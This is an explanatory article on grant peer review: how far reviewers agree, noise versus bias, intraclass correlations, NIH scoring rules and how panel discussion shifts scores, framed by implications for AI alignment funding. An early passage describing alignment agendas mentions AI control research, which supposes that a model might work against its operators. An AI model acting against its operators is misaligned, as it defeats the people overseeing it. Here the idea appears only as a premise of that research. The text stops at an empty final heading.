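# Grant reviewers' agreement, caution and treatment of new ideas: the evidence, and what it implies for AI alignment funding

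## How grants are reviewed and how agreement is measured

In grant peer review, researchers judge which proposals in their own field deserve money. Most competitive science funding is awarded this way. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite an estimate of more than 95 per cent for medical research in the UK. Their survey of 105 papers also found fairly clear evidence that ratings of the same proposal vary considerably between reviewers, and signs of a bias against innovative research.

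How much harm this does depends on how many separate funders an applicant can turn to. Suppose a sound but unusual proposal has a one-in-five chance with any single funder, depending on who reads it. If five funders use separate reviewers, the proposal has a 67 per cent chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five rely on the same few people, or on people who dislike the idea for the same reason, the chance stays near one in five. AI alignment research resembles the second case, with a few funders and a small set of connected evaluators. Nearly all the measurements of whether experts disagree about proposals or share a dislike of new ideas come from medicine and other established sciences, so any account of the effects on alignment research has to begin there.

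AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment research agenda is a line of work based on particular assumptions about where the difficulty lies. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read a neural network's internal computations, and assume these contain structure a person can understand. Researchers in scalable oversight assume that people, with the right help from machines, can keep judging the output of systems more capable than themselves. Researchers in AI control allow for the possibility that a model will work against its operators, and look for ways to limit the damage. Researchers in agent foundations think nobody yet has an adequate theory of what a goal-directed system is. A reviewer who rejects an agenda's starting assumption has a reason to mark down every proposal within it, however well designed.

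### One application at the NIH

Much of the data on grant review comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH sends an application to a study section, a panel of scientists who review proposals in the relevant field. At least three of them write critiques, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), and each gives a preliminary "overall impact" score from 1 to 9. In NIH's guide for reviewers (2025), 1 means exceptional, 5 average and 9 poor.

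For applications due on or after 25 January 2025, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* groups five older criteria into three factors. Reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for its rigor and feasibility, which older forms called "approach". They don't score the third factor, expertise and resources, but state whether the team and its institution are adequate for the proposed work and explain any gap. NIH (2023) intended this yes-or-no judgment to reduce the influence of reputation, good or bad, after hearing complaints that it swayed reviewers too much.

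The overall impact score expresses how likely the project is to have a lasting and powerful influence on its field. Each reviewer decides how much each factor should count, rather than adding up the factor scores, so two reviewers can see the same strengths and weaknesses and still give different overall scores. Reviewers tend to give the most weight to the approach, meaning the project's methods. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), 605 experienced reviewers scored short mock summaries under the older criteria, and the score for approach tracked the overall score more closely than any other.

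The preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses, a step known as triage. Normally the panel discusses the better-scoring half. NIH cut that share after a lapse in federal funding in late 2025 left a backlog of missed meetings. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (NIH, 2026) keeps it at 30 to 35 per cent for the January 2027 round, with more than 35,000 applications under review. NIH now labels the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and can still fund them. For those applications, three separate readings provide nearly all the scientific judgment available to the people who decide what to fund.

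Suppose the biologist's application gets a 2, a 2 and a 3 and goes forward. The panel discusses it, and then every voting member, including those who wrote no critique, enters a final score. According to the University of Arizona's guidance for applicants, NIH multiplies the mean of these scores by ten, so 2.4 becomes 24. Many applications also get a percentile. According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a page from NIH's neurological disorders institute (NINDS), the percentile ranks an application against the others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. An application at the 8th percentile did worse than about 8 per cent of them.

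At an NIH institute, program staff draw up a funding plan, an advisory council carries out a second review, and the director makes the final decision, so neither number settles the award. About half of the institutes used to set a payline, a score or percentile cutoff within which they funded most applications. In November, NIH (2025) announced that institutes would stop relying on paylines from the January 2026 council round and would weigh the whole review along with their priorities, the applicant's career stage, geographic balance and the money available. Institute directors writing for NIH (2026) conceded that applicants may now find it harder to judge their chances from their scores.

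In August 2026 NIH proposed a further change, which would limit the reported outcomes to three: "most competitive" for the top quarter of scores, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed". Panels would still score applications and NIH would still compute the averages, but applicants, program staff, advisory councils and directors would not see them. NIH argues, in part, that scores are estimates with limited power to tell applications apart. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) accepts that scores may fail to separate two closely ranked applications, but objects that the plan would reduce peer review to something like an eligibility screen and give administrators more influence. By contrast, Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, had said at a webinar that NIH (2026) summarised in August that, in his opinion, the broader strategy makes reviewers' input more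 valuable. The plan was still a proposal in early November, when Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) set out that group's concerns.

In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous biomedical researcher DrugMonkey (2026) puts the NIH's success rate at about 13 per cent in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20 per cent. At that rate, roughly half of the "most competitive" applications would go unfunded even if no others received money, and staff would choose which to fund without the panel's ranking. Staff would also be inconsistent in their choices, but nobody could measure this with only one staff recommendation per application.

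### Noise and bias

Scores can be wrong because of bias or noise. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but low and to the left, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight, while a noisy team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. In grant review, bias is an error that pushes judgments of a kind of proposal in one direction, and noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same proposal.

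*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) relates bias and noise to overall error with the formula mean squared error = bias² + noise². Suppose a proposal deserves a 3 and three reviewers give it a 3, a 4 and a 5. The errors are 0, 1 and 2. Their average, 1, is the bias, and their variance, 2/3, is the squared noise. The mean squared error is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or 5/3, which equals 1² + 2/3. The average score is 4, a point too harsh, and adding more reviewers with the same bias would not bring it closer to 3.

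Noise has several sources, which Sibony and Sunstein explain in *Noise* using the example of judges who sentence criminals. One source is level noise, a difference in overall severity: one judge is tougher than another across all cases. Study sections may differ in a similar way. In the survey behind NIH's *Enhancing Peer Review Survey Results Report* (2017), most program officers did not agree that panels used a consistent range of scores. Uneven severity could explain this, but so could some panels receiving better applications. Percentiles correct for uneven severity by comparing an application only with others from its own panel, but they also erase any real difference in quality between panels.

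Pattern noise arises because people react differently to particular cases. One reviewer may accept limited preliminary data when the question is important while another does not, so they may rank two proposals in opposite orders even if they are equally strict on average. Sibony and Sunstein think this is often the largest source of noise. It is also hard to trace to anything a funder records about its reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) tested a range of reviewer and application characteristics on 134,991 Norwegian reviews and found mostly small effects on agreement.

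Occasion noise is a person's disagreement with their own earlier judgment. Schmaling and Gallo asked some of their reviewers to score the same summaries again two weeks later, and 83 did. For a proposal without weaknesses, the correlation between the first and second overall scores was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. For a proposal with a risky approach, it was 0.00, so reviewers' first scores did not predict their second. But only 26 people rescored that proposal, and the correlation was 0.62 for a proposal with both a risky approach and a risky investigator, so the zero is weak evidence by itself.

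### From a table of scores to a number

Researchers usually measure reviewer agreement, or inter-rater reliability, with the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals.

| Proposal | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| S | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
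| Reviewer's mean | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The squared distances of the twelve scores from their row means sum to 20, and dividing by 8 (two degrees of freedom for each of four rows) gives a within-row variance of 2.5. The row means have a variance of 1.67. Some of that is due to chance, because averages of three noisy scores would vary even for four identical proposals, with a variance of 2.5/3 = 0.83. Subtracting this leaves 0.83 as the variance due to the proposals. The ICC for one reviewer is then 0.83/(0.83 + 2.5) = 0.25, which means that a quarter of the variation in single scores comes from the proposals and three quarters from the reviewers.

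The several versions of the ICC treat level noise differently. Reviewer C is two points harsher than reviewer A on average. A "consistency" ICC ignores such gaps and comes to 0.33 for this table, while an "absolute agreement" ICC counts them as disagreement and comes to 0.29. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing all the versions, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value shows that some raters are systematically more severe, which makes the simple version worked out above misleading. Funders' records rarely allow all the versions to be computed. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed data from the Austrian Science Fund in which 18,357 reviewers had written 23,977 reviews. Most reviewers had read only one proposal, which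 is too few to tell whether a low score reflects a harsh reviewer or a weak proposal.

An ICC also depends on which proposals are in the set. If we keep only P and Q, the two best, the same formula gives −0.2, which in practice means no detectable agreement, even though no reviewer has changed a score. Statisticians call this range restriction. When proposals are of similar quality, reviewers have little real difference to agree about.

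Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to proposals at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table above has an alpha of 0.21 when disagreement is measured by squared differences.

Funders seldom rely on one reviewer, so the reliability of an average matters more to them. Averaging n scores leaves the variance between proposals as it was and divides the variance of the noise by n. Put that into the definition of the ICC and the result is the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the ICC for one reviewer and r_n the ICC for the average of n:

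$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Mutz and colleagues found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 in Austria. The average of three reviewers' scores would then have a reliability of 3 × 0.26/(1 + 2 × 0.26) = 0.78/1.52, or about 0.51. Ten reviewers would reach 0.78, and twelve would be needed to pass 0.80. Two funders may therefore have equally consistent reviewers even if one reports 0.51 and the other 0.26, if the higher figure describes averages of three scores and the lower one describes single scores.

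The formula holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent, so twenty panel members who vote after hearing the same three colleagues speak do not count as twenty reviewers.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kahneman and colleagues ask readers to imagine looking at shooting targets from behind, where they can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. They can still tell how widely the shots are scattered, but not whether the shots are biased in one direction. Similarly, researchers can study how much reviewers agree without knowing which proposals were good, but agreement cannot show that the reviewers were right.

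The invented table can illustrate this danger. Suppose that R and S are the novel proposals, that the scores shown are free of bias, and that all three reviewers then add two points to each novel proposal because it is unfamiliar. The means of R and S rise to 6 and 7. The scatter inside the rows stays at 2.5, but the proposals now lie further apart, so the ICC rises from 0.25 to 0.66 for one reviewer and from 0.50 to 0.85 for the average of three. The panel is now much more reliable by the usual measure, although the only change is that its reviewers penalize novelty.

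Low agreement limits how well reviewers' scores can predict anything. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With the Austrian figure, that maximum is 0.51 for a single reviewer and 0.72 for the average of three. High agreement does not show that scores predict well, because reviewers who share a mistaken preference will fall short of the maximum, and the shared preference may raise their ICC.

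## How far reviewers agree about the same proposal

Published reliabilities for grant review run from zero to about 0.67. A score with a reliability of zero cannot predict anything, while one with a reliability of 0.67 could have a correlation of up to 0.82 with a project's results. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured. Some studies report the reliability of a single reviewer's score, and others report the reliability of an average of three or four. Some included every application a funder received, while others included only those that were eventually funded.

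### The same proposals, reviewed twice

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a test in which a second set of reviewers scored 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 25 funded and 25 rejected from each of three fields. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes the test and disputes its conclusions. NSF's group and the new group each averaged between three and four reviewers per proposal. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics.

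Because the two groups worked independently, these correlations estimate the reliability of an average of nearly four scores. For solid-state physics, the variance was about 24 between proposals and about 49 among reviewers of the same proposal, so the ICC for one reviewer was 24/(24 + 49), or 0.33. Averaging four scores reduces the variance due to reviewers from 49 to about 12 and raises the ICC to 24/(24 + 12), or 0.67.

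Cole and his colleagues ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each group's scores. About a quarter landed in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. If the rankings were random, about half would. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad objects that counting these "reversals" adds nothing to the correlations, and the arithmetic supports him. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.62 implies that 29 per cent of proposals will move between the top and bottom halves. Even a correlation of 0.9 implies 14 per cent. Many of these proposals are near the midpoint, where a small difference in score is enough to move them. A proposal that changes halves would also not necessarily get a different funding decision, because NSF's program directors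 read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings. Across ten NSF programs in 1975, average ratings accounted for only 30 to 54 per cent of the variation in funding decisions.

### Two studies that found little agreement

Experiments with NIH applications have produced much lower figures. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 cancer researchers and 25 real applications. NIH had funded 16 of these on first submission and the other nine after resubmission. The estimated reliability of the reviewers' 83 individual scores was zero (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.14). According to The Incidental Economist's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas*, scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.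 Applications funded on first submission also scored no better than those funded after resubmission.

The reviewers' written critiques showed no agreement either. Pier and her colleagues also compared the number of weaknesses each reviewer listed with the score that reviewer gave. In an account from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Pier explains that each reviewer was very consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. One reviewer might give a proposal with three weaknesses a 3 and another might give it a 5.

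Schmaling and Gallo came close to testing this step alone, because their mock summaries already listed the strengths and weaknesses. When a summary had no weaknesses, 55 per cent of reviewers gave the same overall score, a 2. When the approach was risky, the most common score was a 3, and only 30 per cent chose it. When both the approach and the investigator were risky, the most common score was a 5, chosen by 29 per cent, although the mean was 4. The standard deviation rose from 0.93 points for the summary with no weaknesses to 1.35 for the one with both risks. So reviewers who see the same list of weaknesses can still differ by several points over how much those weaknesses matter.

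With only 25 applications and about three scores for each, Pier and her colleagues could have missed a modest amount of agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had far more scores per application. Their data came from an experiment on bias in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 applications for the R01, NIH's main grant for research projects. About 26 scientists reviewed each application. NIH had funded half of the applications as submitted. The other half were the original versions of applications that NIH rejected at first and funded after revision.

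For overall impact, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, which corresponds to about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reaching even 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where the three-reviewer average had a reliability of 0.29, or 0.35 if some reviewers scoring more harshly overall doesn't count as disagreement. Agreement was particularly poor on significance and innovation. For significance, reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers, which implies a reliability of only 0.13 to 0.15 for the usual three.

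Forscher and his colleagues suspect that reviewers agree about investigators because they can count publications and past grants. Reputation is a less likely explanation, since the experimenters replaced all the names with invented ones. Counting would produce agreement whether or not it identifies good research. Reviewers have nothing comparable to count when they rate significance and innovation, which require judging what a result would be worth.

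Unlike in real NIH review, every participant in the experiment acted as a primary reviewer, the role with the most responsibility, which may have raised agreement. But the reviewers also never discussed the applications, and no grant depended on what they wrote, both of which may have lowered it.

### Larger samples

Funders' own records cover many more proposals, including rejected ones. Mutz and colleagues studied 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund from every field of research, of which the Fund approved about 44 per cent. They found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. With 2.8 reviewers per proposal, the average score had a reliability of 0.50.

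The highest figure for a large program comes from the Marie Curie Actions, the European Union's funding for researchers' training and moves between countries. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) analysed 24,897 proposals with three reviewers each and reported an ICC of 0.67. It does not specify whether this is for one reviewer or for the average of three, but its other results suggest the average. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. An ICC of 0.67 for the average of three implies about 0.40 for one reviewer, which fits those correlations because an overall score is usually a little more reliable than its parts.

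*A retrospective analysis of the peer review of more than 75,000 Marie Curie proposals* (Pina, Buljan and colleagues, 2021) describes agreement between reviewers as high, partly because their scores for a typical proposal lay an average of only 5.4 points from that proposal's mean score, on a scale of 0 to 100. Pina's employer ran the reviews. Reviewers can differ considerably even when the average deviation is that small. Scores of 72, 80 and 88, for example, have an average deviation of 5.3. Final scores averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 11, so a 72 would put a proposal in roughly the bottom quarter and an 88 in the top quarter. Among 50,727 proposals from 2014 to 2018, all three scores were within 10 points of each other in 25 per cent of cases, and in 12 per cent no two scores were that close.

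The Marie Curie data also suggest that reviewers don't always agree most about the researcher. Different reviewers' scores for the researcher correlated at about 0.30, much the same as for scientific quality, but below the correlation of about 0.36 for training and for implementation. One reviewer's scores on different criteria correlated more strongly, at 0.56 to 0.74. Reviewers apparently formed a general impression of a proposal and then scored every criterion to match it. If so, the separate scores give a funder much less independent information than the form implies.

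The Norwegian study by Hesselberg and colleagues, from September 2026, covers the country's research council, its cancer society, and the Dam and Kavli foundations. The researchers could use 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews in their main analysis. The ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 in their abstract are for scores averaged over 3.5 to 4.7 reviews. For a single reviewer, the ICC was 0.18 at Dam, 0.23 at the research council, 0.26 at Kavli and 0.29 at the cancer society. Norwegian reviewers therefore agreed about as well as Austrian ones.

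The table puts the studies on the same footing. The single-reviewer figures marked "calculated" come from applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse.

| Study | Proposals | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole, Cole and Simon | 150 | about 0.3 (calculated) | 0.60–0.66 (nearly 4 reviewers) |
| Mutz and colleagues | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8 reviewers) |
| Pina and colleagues | 24,897 | about 0.40 (calculated) | 0.67 (3 reviewers) |
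| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5–4.7 reviewers) |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 | about 0.08 (calculated) | 0.2 (3 reviewers) |
| Pier and colleagues | 25 | 0 | 0 |

In the four studies that include many rejected proposals, a single reviewer's score has a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The two very low results come from small sets of applications, all of which the NIH eventually funded.

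### Where the disagreement comes from

Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the sources of disagreement. For each review, they measured how far the score, on a scale of 1 to 7, lay from the application's average, and found a mean distance of 0.57 points. They then examined why this distance varied between reviews, so the percentages that follow are shares of the variation in disagreement, not of the variation in scores.

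Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1 per cent. Another 24.1 per cent came from the applications, because some provoked more disagreement than others. Funders accounted for 17.0 per cent, but nearly all of that came from Kavli, which had only twelve reviewers, and the share fell to 0.5 per cent when the researchers left Kavli out. Funding programs accounted for another 0.5 per cent. The remaining 55.2 per cent was specific to one reviewer's reading of one application. This remainder combines pattern noise with occasion noise, which nobody can separate when each reviewer scores an application only once.

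The 3.1 per cent measures severity only indirectly, since a reviewer can differ from the average by being harsh, generous or erratic. When the researchers removed every reviewer's tendency to score high or low, average disagreement fell by 0.009 points, or about 1.5 per cent, so a funder that corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers would gain very little, at least in Norway. In the American experiment, Forscher and his colleagues found some consistent differences in severity, but these too were much smaller than the unexplained variation.

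This makes it hard to improve agreement by choosing or training reviewers differently. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent systematic review from Cochrane that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works. They expect more from clearer criteria, worked examples of what each score means and more reviewers per application. In their own data, in-depth reviews showed about 6 per cent less disagreement than ordinary panel reviews, which is modest support for asking more of each reviewer. But funders did not assign the two kinds of review at random, so other differences between the applications or reviewers could explain the gap.

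### What a sample of good proposals hides

In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant review*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue that results like Pier's are weak evidence about peer review as a whole because of range restriction: the studies included only applications that eventually won funding.

They show this with 72 biomedical applications, each with three reviewers. Across all 72, the ICC for one reviewer was 0.37. When they kept only the applications with the best average scores, the estimate fell sharply and was sometimes exactly zero. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, the ICC for one reviewer also fell, from 0.34 across the full range to zero without roughly the weakest third. Schmaling and Gallo report that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.61 to 0.64 in these two full-range samples.

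Having few reviewers adds to the problem. With two or three scores per proposal, the average scores can by chance lie closer together than expected, and the usual software then estimates the variance between proposals as zero even though the true value is positive. Erosheva and her colleagues advise against estimating reliability from restricted samples at all, and say that anyone who does should at least call the result "local".

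The Norwegian data are a clear example of range restriction. Dam's reviewers differed least in their scores, by an average of 0.54 points from the mean, yet Dam had the lowest single-reviewer ICC, 0.18. Kavli's reviewers differed by an average of 1.00 point from the mean and had an ICC of 0.26. Dam's ICC was lower because its scores were bunched together, with a standard deviation of 0.84 compared with 1.64 at Kavli, so even small disagreements between reviewers were large relative to the differences between applications.

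The same reasoning helps explain an apparent conflict between results from Austria and Norway. In Austria the humanities had the highest ICC, while in Norway reviewers in the humanities disagreed the most. Mutz and colleagues estimated the variance between the Austrian proposals at 80.6 in the humanities and 35.5 in the natural sciences. Subtracting these from the total variance leaves reviewer noise of about 157 in the humanities and 134 in the natural sciences. Austrian reviewers in the humanities were thus slightly noisier too, but the proposals they read differed so much more that their ICC was still higher.

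The objection is sound, but the demonstration exaggerates how far it explains the low NIH results. Erosheva and her colleagues selected the top applications using the same scores they then tested for agreement. An application can enter such a group because its three reviewers happened to be generous. Selecting on the average score narrows the differences between applications' averages, including differences due to luck, but the scores each application gets from its reviewers remain as spread out as before. The applications in Pier's and Forscher's studies had won funding on the judgments of other reviewers, so this extra narrowing did not affect them.

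A rough calculation shows the difference. It sets the variance between proposals at 1 and the variance from reviewer noise at 1.94, which gives an ICC of 1/2.94, or 0.34, as in the full NIH sample. It also assumes that quality and noise are normally distributed and that NIH funds the best fifth of proposals.

- If NIH identifies the best fifth perfectly, the variance between proposals falls to 0.22. New reviewers of those proposals would have an ICC of 0.22/(0.22 + 1.94), or 0.10.
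- If NIH selects on an average of three scores, some weaker proposals get through and some better ones miss out. The variance falls only to 0.52, and the ICC to 0.21.

Pier's confidence interval, 0 to 0.14, includes the first figure but not the second. Range restriction can therefore explain the result if NIH's original selection was very accurate, but cannot fully explain it if the selection was as noisy as three reviewers' scores usually are. Anyone who uses range restriction to defend peer review has to assume that peer review had already worked well on these 25 applications.

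Forscher's result is harder to explain by range restriction. An ICC of 0.08 would require the variance between proposals to fall to about 0.16, lower than if NIH had picked the best fifth without error. Yet half of those applications were versions that NIH had rejected, and the original panel scores ranged from 1.4 to 5.7. Perhaps scientists who read three applications for an experiment score less consistently than study section members, who see many applications and have real money to allocate. If so, 0.08 understates agreement at NIH for a reason other than range restriction.

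Reviewers' scores are not arbitrary, since they separate good applications from bad ones to some extent. But at the usual reliability, chance still strongly affects which applications rank near the top, where funders have to choose. Suppose two independent groups of three reviewers score the same large set of applications, and each group's average has a reliability of 0.61. If the scores are normally distributed, only about half of the first group's top fifth would also be in the second group's top fifth, and about one in six would be in the second group's bottom half.

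*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* shows the same contrast between weak and strong applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from how agreement was counted. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and "fundable" meant a score better than 2, so two reviewers could give a 2.5 and a 4.5 and still agree to reject. The reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications, as Marie Curie reviewers' scores also were.

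Erosheva and her colleagues also raise the possibility that reviewers would make finer distinctions if they saw only strong applications and were told to compare them with one another. NIH and similar funders instead ask reviewers to rate each application on a scale from exceptional to poor, so we can't tell from existing scores whether they would.

The objection applies less to the finding about how reviewers turn weaknesses into scores. Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers gave widely different scores to the same summary, so similarity between proposals cannot explain the differences. Their experiment does not show how large this problem is in real reviews, where reviewers also differ in what they notice.

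### When disagreement is useful

Harnad's more basic objection is that Cole and his colleagues treated disagreement among reviewers as chance. He argues that science advances partly through argument, and that reviewers who disagree for good reasons give a funder information. NSF's program directors seem to have agreed, since they tended to ask for more reviews when the first four conflicted sharply.

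Suppose a clinician gives a proposal a strong score of 2 because the question matters to patients, and a statistician gives it a weak 6 because the trial is too small to answer the question. Both may be right, but the average of 4 suggests a middling proposal, which neither of them described. A program director who reads both critiques could ask for a larger trial and end up with an excellent project. A funder that only ranks applications by average score loses this benefit of disagreement and is left with the noise it adds to the scores.

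Hesselberg and colleagues note that high agreement can be a warning sign, because reviewers who nearly always agree may be too alike to catch one another's oversights. They had expected outside specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found about 15 per cent more disagreement among the specialists. This may be because specialists see real controversies that generalists would miss, or because funders send them the most complex applications. The data cannot separate these explanations.

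Still, much disagreement does not come from differences in expertise. In Schmaling and Gallo's retest after two weeks, the reliability of reviewers' repeated scores, averaged across overall impact and the five criteria, was only 0.52 even for the flawless summary. A reviewer's field of knowledge does not change in two weeks, so differences in expertise cannot explain these changes in score.

Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a funding process is unreliable whenever a plausible change of reviewers would probably reverse the decision, even if the reviewers have good reasons to disagree. Adding reviewers would make decisions more reliable without requiring them to agree. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good", the Norwegian cancer society would need 8 reviewers per application and Dam would need 14 or 15, but both now use fewer than five.

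## How panels turn separate scores into one decision

Usually, reviewers discuss a proposal after scoring it, which lets them correct one another's mistakes, and the funder then combines their scores, normally by averaging them. Either step can change which proposals win, even if nobody learns anything new about their quality.

### Four panels with the same applications

For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed the panel meetings in the experiment with 25 cancer applications. Four panels of 8 to 12 reviewers drew on the same applications and followed NIH's procedure, in which three reviewers are assigned to each application and the panel discusses the better-scoring half.

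Before the meetings, Krippendorff's alpha across all the assigned reviewers was 0.08, barely better than chance. The table shows how agreement then changed. The within-panel figures measure agreement between individual members' scores and are averaged over the four panels. The between-panel figures measure agreement between the panels' average scores.

| Scores compared | Alpha within panels | Alpha between panels |
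|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

So members of the same panel largely came to agree, but their conclusion did not help predict another panel's. One application had a preliminary average of 3.0 in two panels. In the first panel, all three assigned reviewers had moved to a 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then said that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score", meaning a favorable one. All three changed to a 5, and the panel's final score was 50. The second panel gave the same application a 30. A third panel had ranked it in the bottom half and never discussed it.

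A final score can be thought of as the sum of three parts: the application's quality, the effect of that panel's conversation, and the member's remaining difference from the group. Alpha within a panel counts the first two parts as agreement, but only the first would carry over to another panel. In the experiment, agreement with other panels was about zero. A funder who saw one panel with an alpha of 0.67 would expect a second panel to produce almost the same scores, because the Spearman-Brown formula, applied to ten members, gives the panel's average a reliability of 0.95. Once the members had talked, their errors were no longer independent, so their consensus was much weaker evidence than ten separate opinions would have been.

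NIH's voting rules also encourage panel members to give similar scores. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and NIH expects everyone else to vote within that range or say they are going outside it. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, describe the other members' scores as anchored to those they have just heard. NHMRC (2025), Australia's main public funder of medical research, also found that its panel members tended to follow the two primary reviewers.

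Pier's team also counted 71 remarks in which members justified a score or challenged someone else's, of which 15 were challenges. Panels with more challenges had more score changes (a correlation of 0.98), but a correlation across only four panels is weak evidence that the challenges caused the changes.

The evidence is thin for the study's stronger conclusion, that discussion makes panels disagree more with each other. The alpha of 0.23 between panels covers all the applications, whereas the later figures cover only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications, alpha between panels was already −0.01 before the meetings. Pier and colleagues also compared 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, and found that the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points. But the comparison included a panel's score only if that panel had ranked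 the application in its top half, which kept the starting averages close together. Even random changes would then have tended to widen the gap.

Range restriction is a problem here too, because NIH eventually funded all 25 applications. A Finnish experiment largely avoids both problems. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that both assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's health research council. As Pier and colleagues report, discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable. Together, the two experiments give good reason to doubt that agreement within one panel will carry over to another, but no good reason to think that meetings make scores worse.

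### The case for meeting

Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, argues that reviewers prepare more systematically when they expect to defend their opinions in front of colleagues, because their reputations are at stake. Comparing scores before and after a discussion would miss this benefit, because the preliminary scores would already reflect it. Oxley also argues that discussion lets members pool and check their assessments, although the analysis is exploratory and finds that the benefits depend on the task. NHMRC considers panels particularly suitable for complex projects such as clinical trials, where a single reviewer may not have all the necessary expertise.

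These benefits would not necessarily make two panels agree more. A panel with a statistician may rightly reject a trial because of a flaw that another panel misses. Measures of agreement don't distinguish this kind of correction from a case where a chair's offhand remark changes three scores.

Panel discussion doesn't change the funding outcome for most proposals. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line. In the Marie Curie program, where three reviewers meet to agree on a score for each proposal, Pina and colleagues found that the agreed score was usually close to the reviewers' independent ones.

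When discussion changes scores, it tends to make them worse. NHMRC found that this was the most common result in its panels, and *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion in teleconference and face-to-face* found the same pattern whether panels met in person or by telephone. If every proposal lost the same amount, the ranking would not change, so the effect on funding depends on which proposals lose most.

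In a German trial, the Volkswagen Foundation assessed the same proposals with a panel and with distributed peer review, in which applicants to a funding call score one another's proposals without needing to meet. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* (2025) reports that three proposals won under both methods. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) describes this as some overlap. The two methods also used different reviewers, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the panel's discussion.

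### What reviewers do when they see other scores

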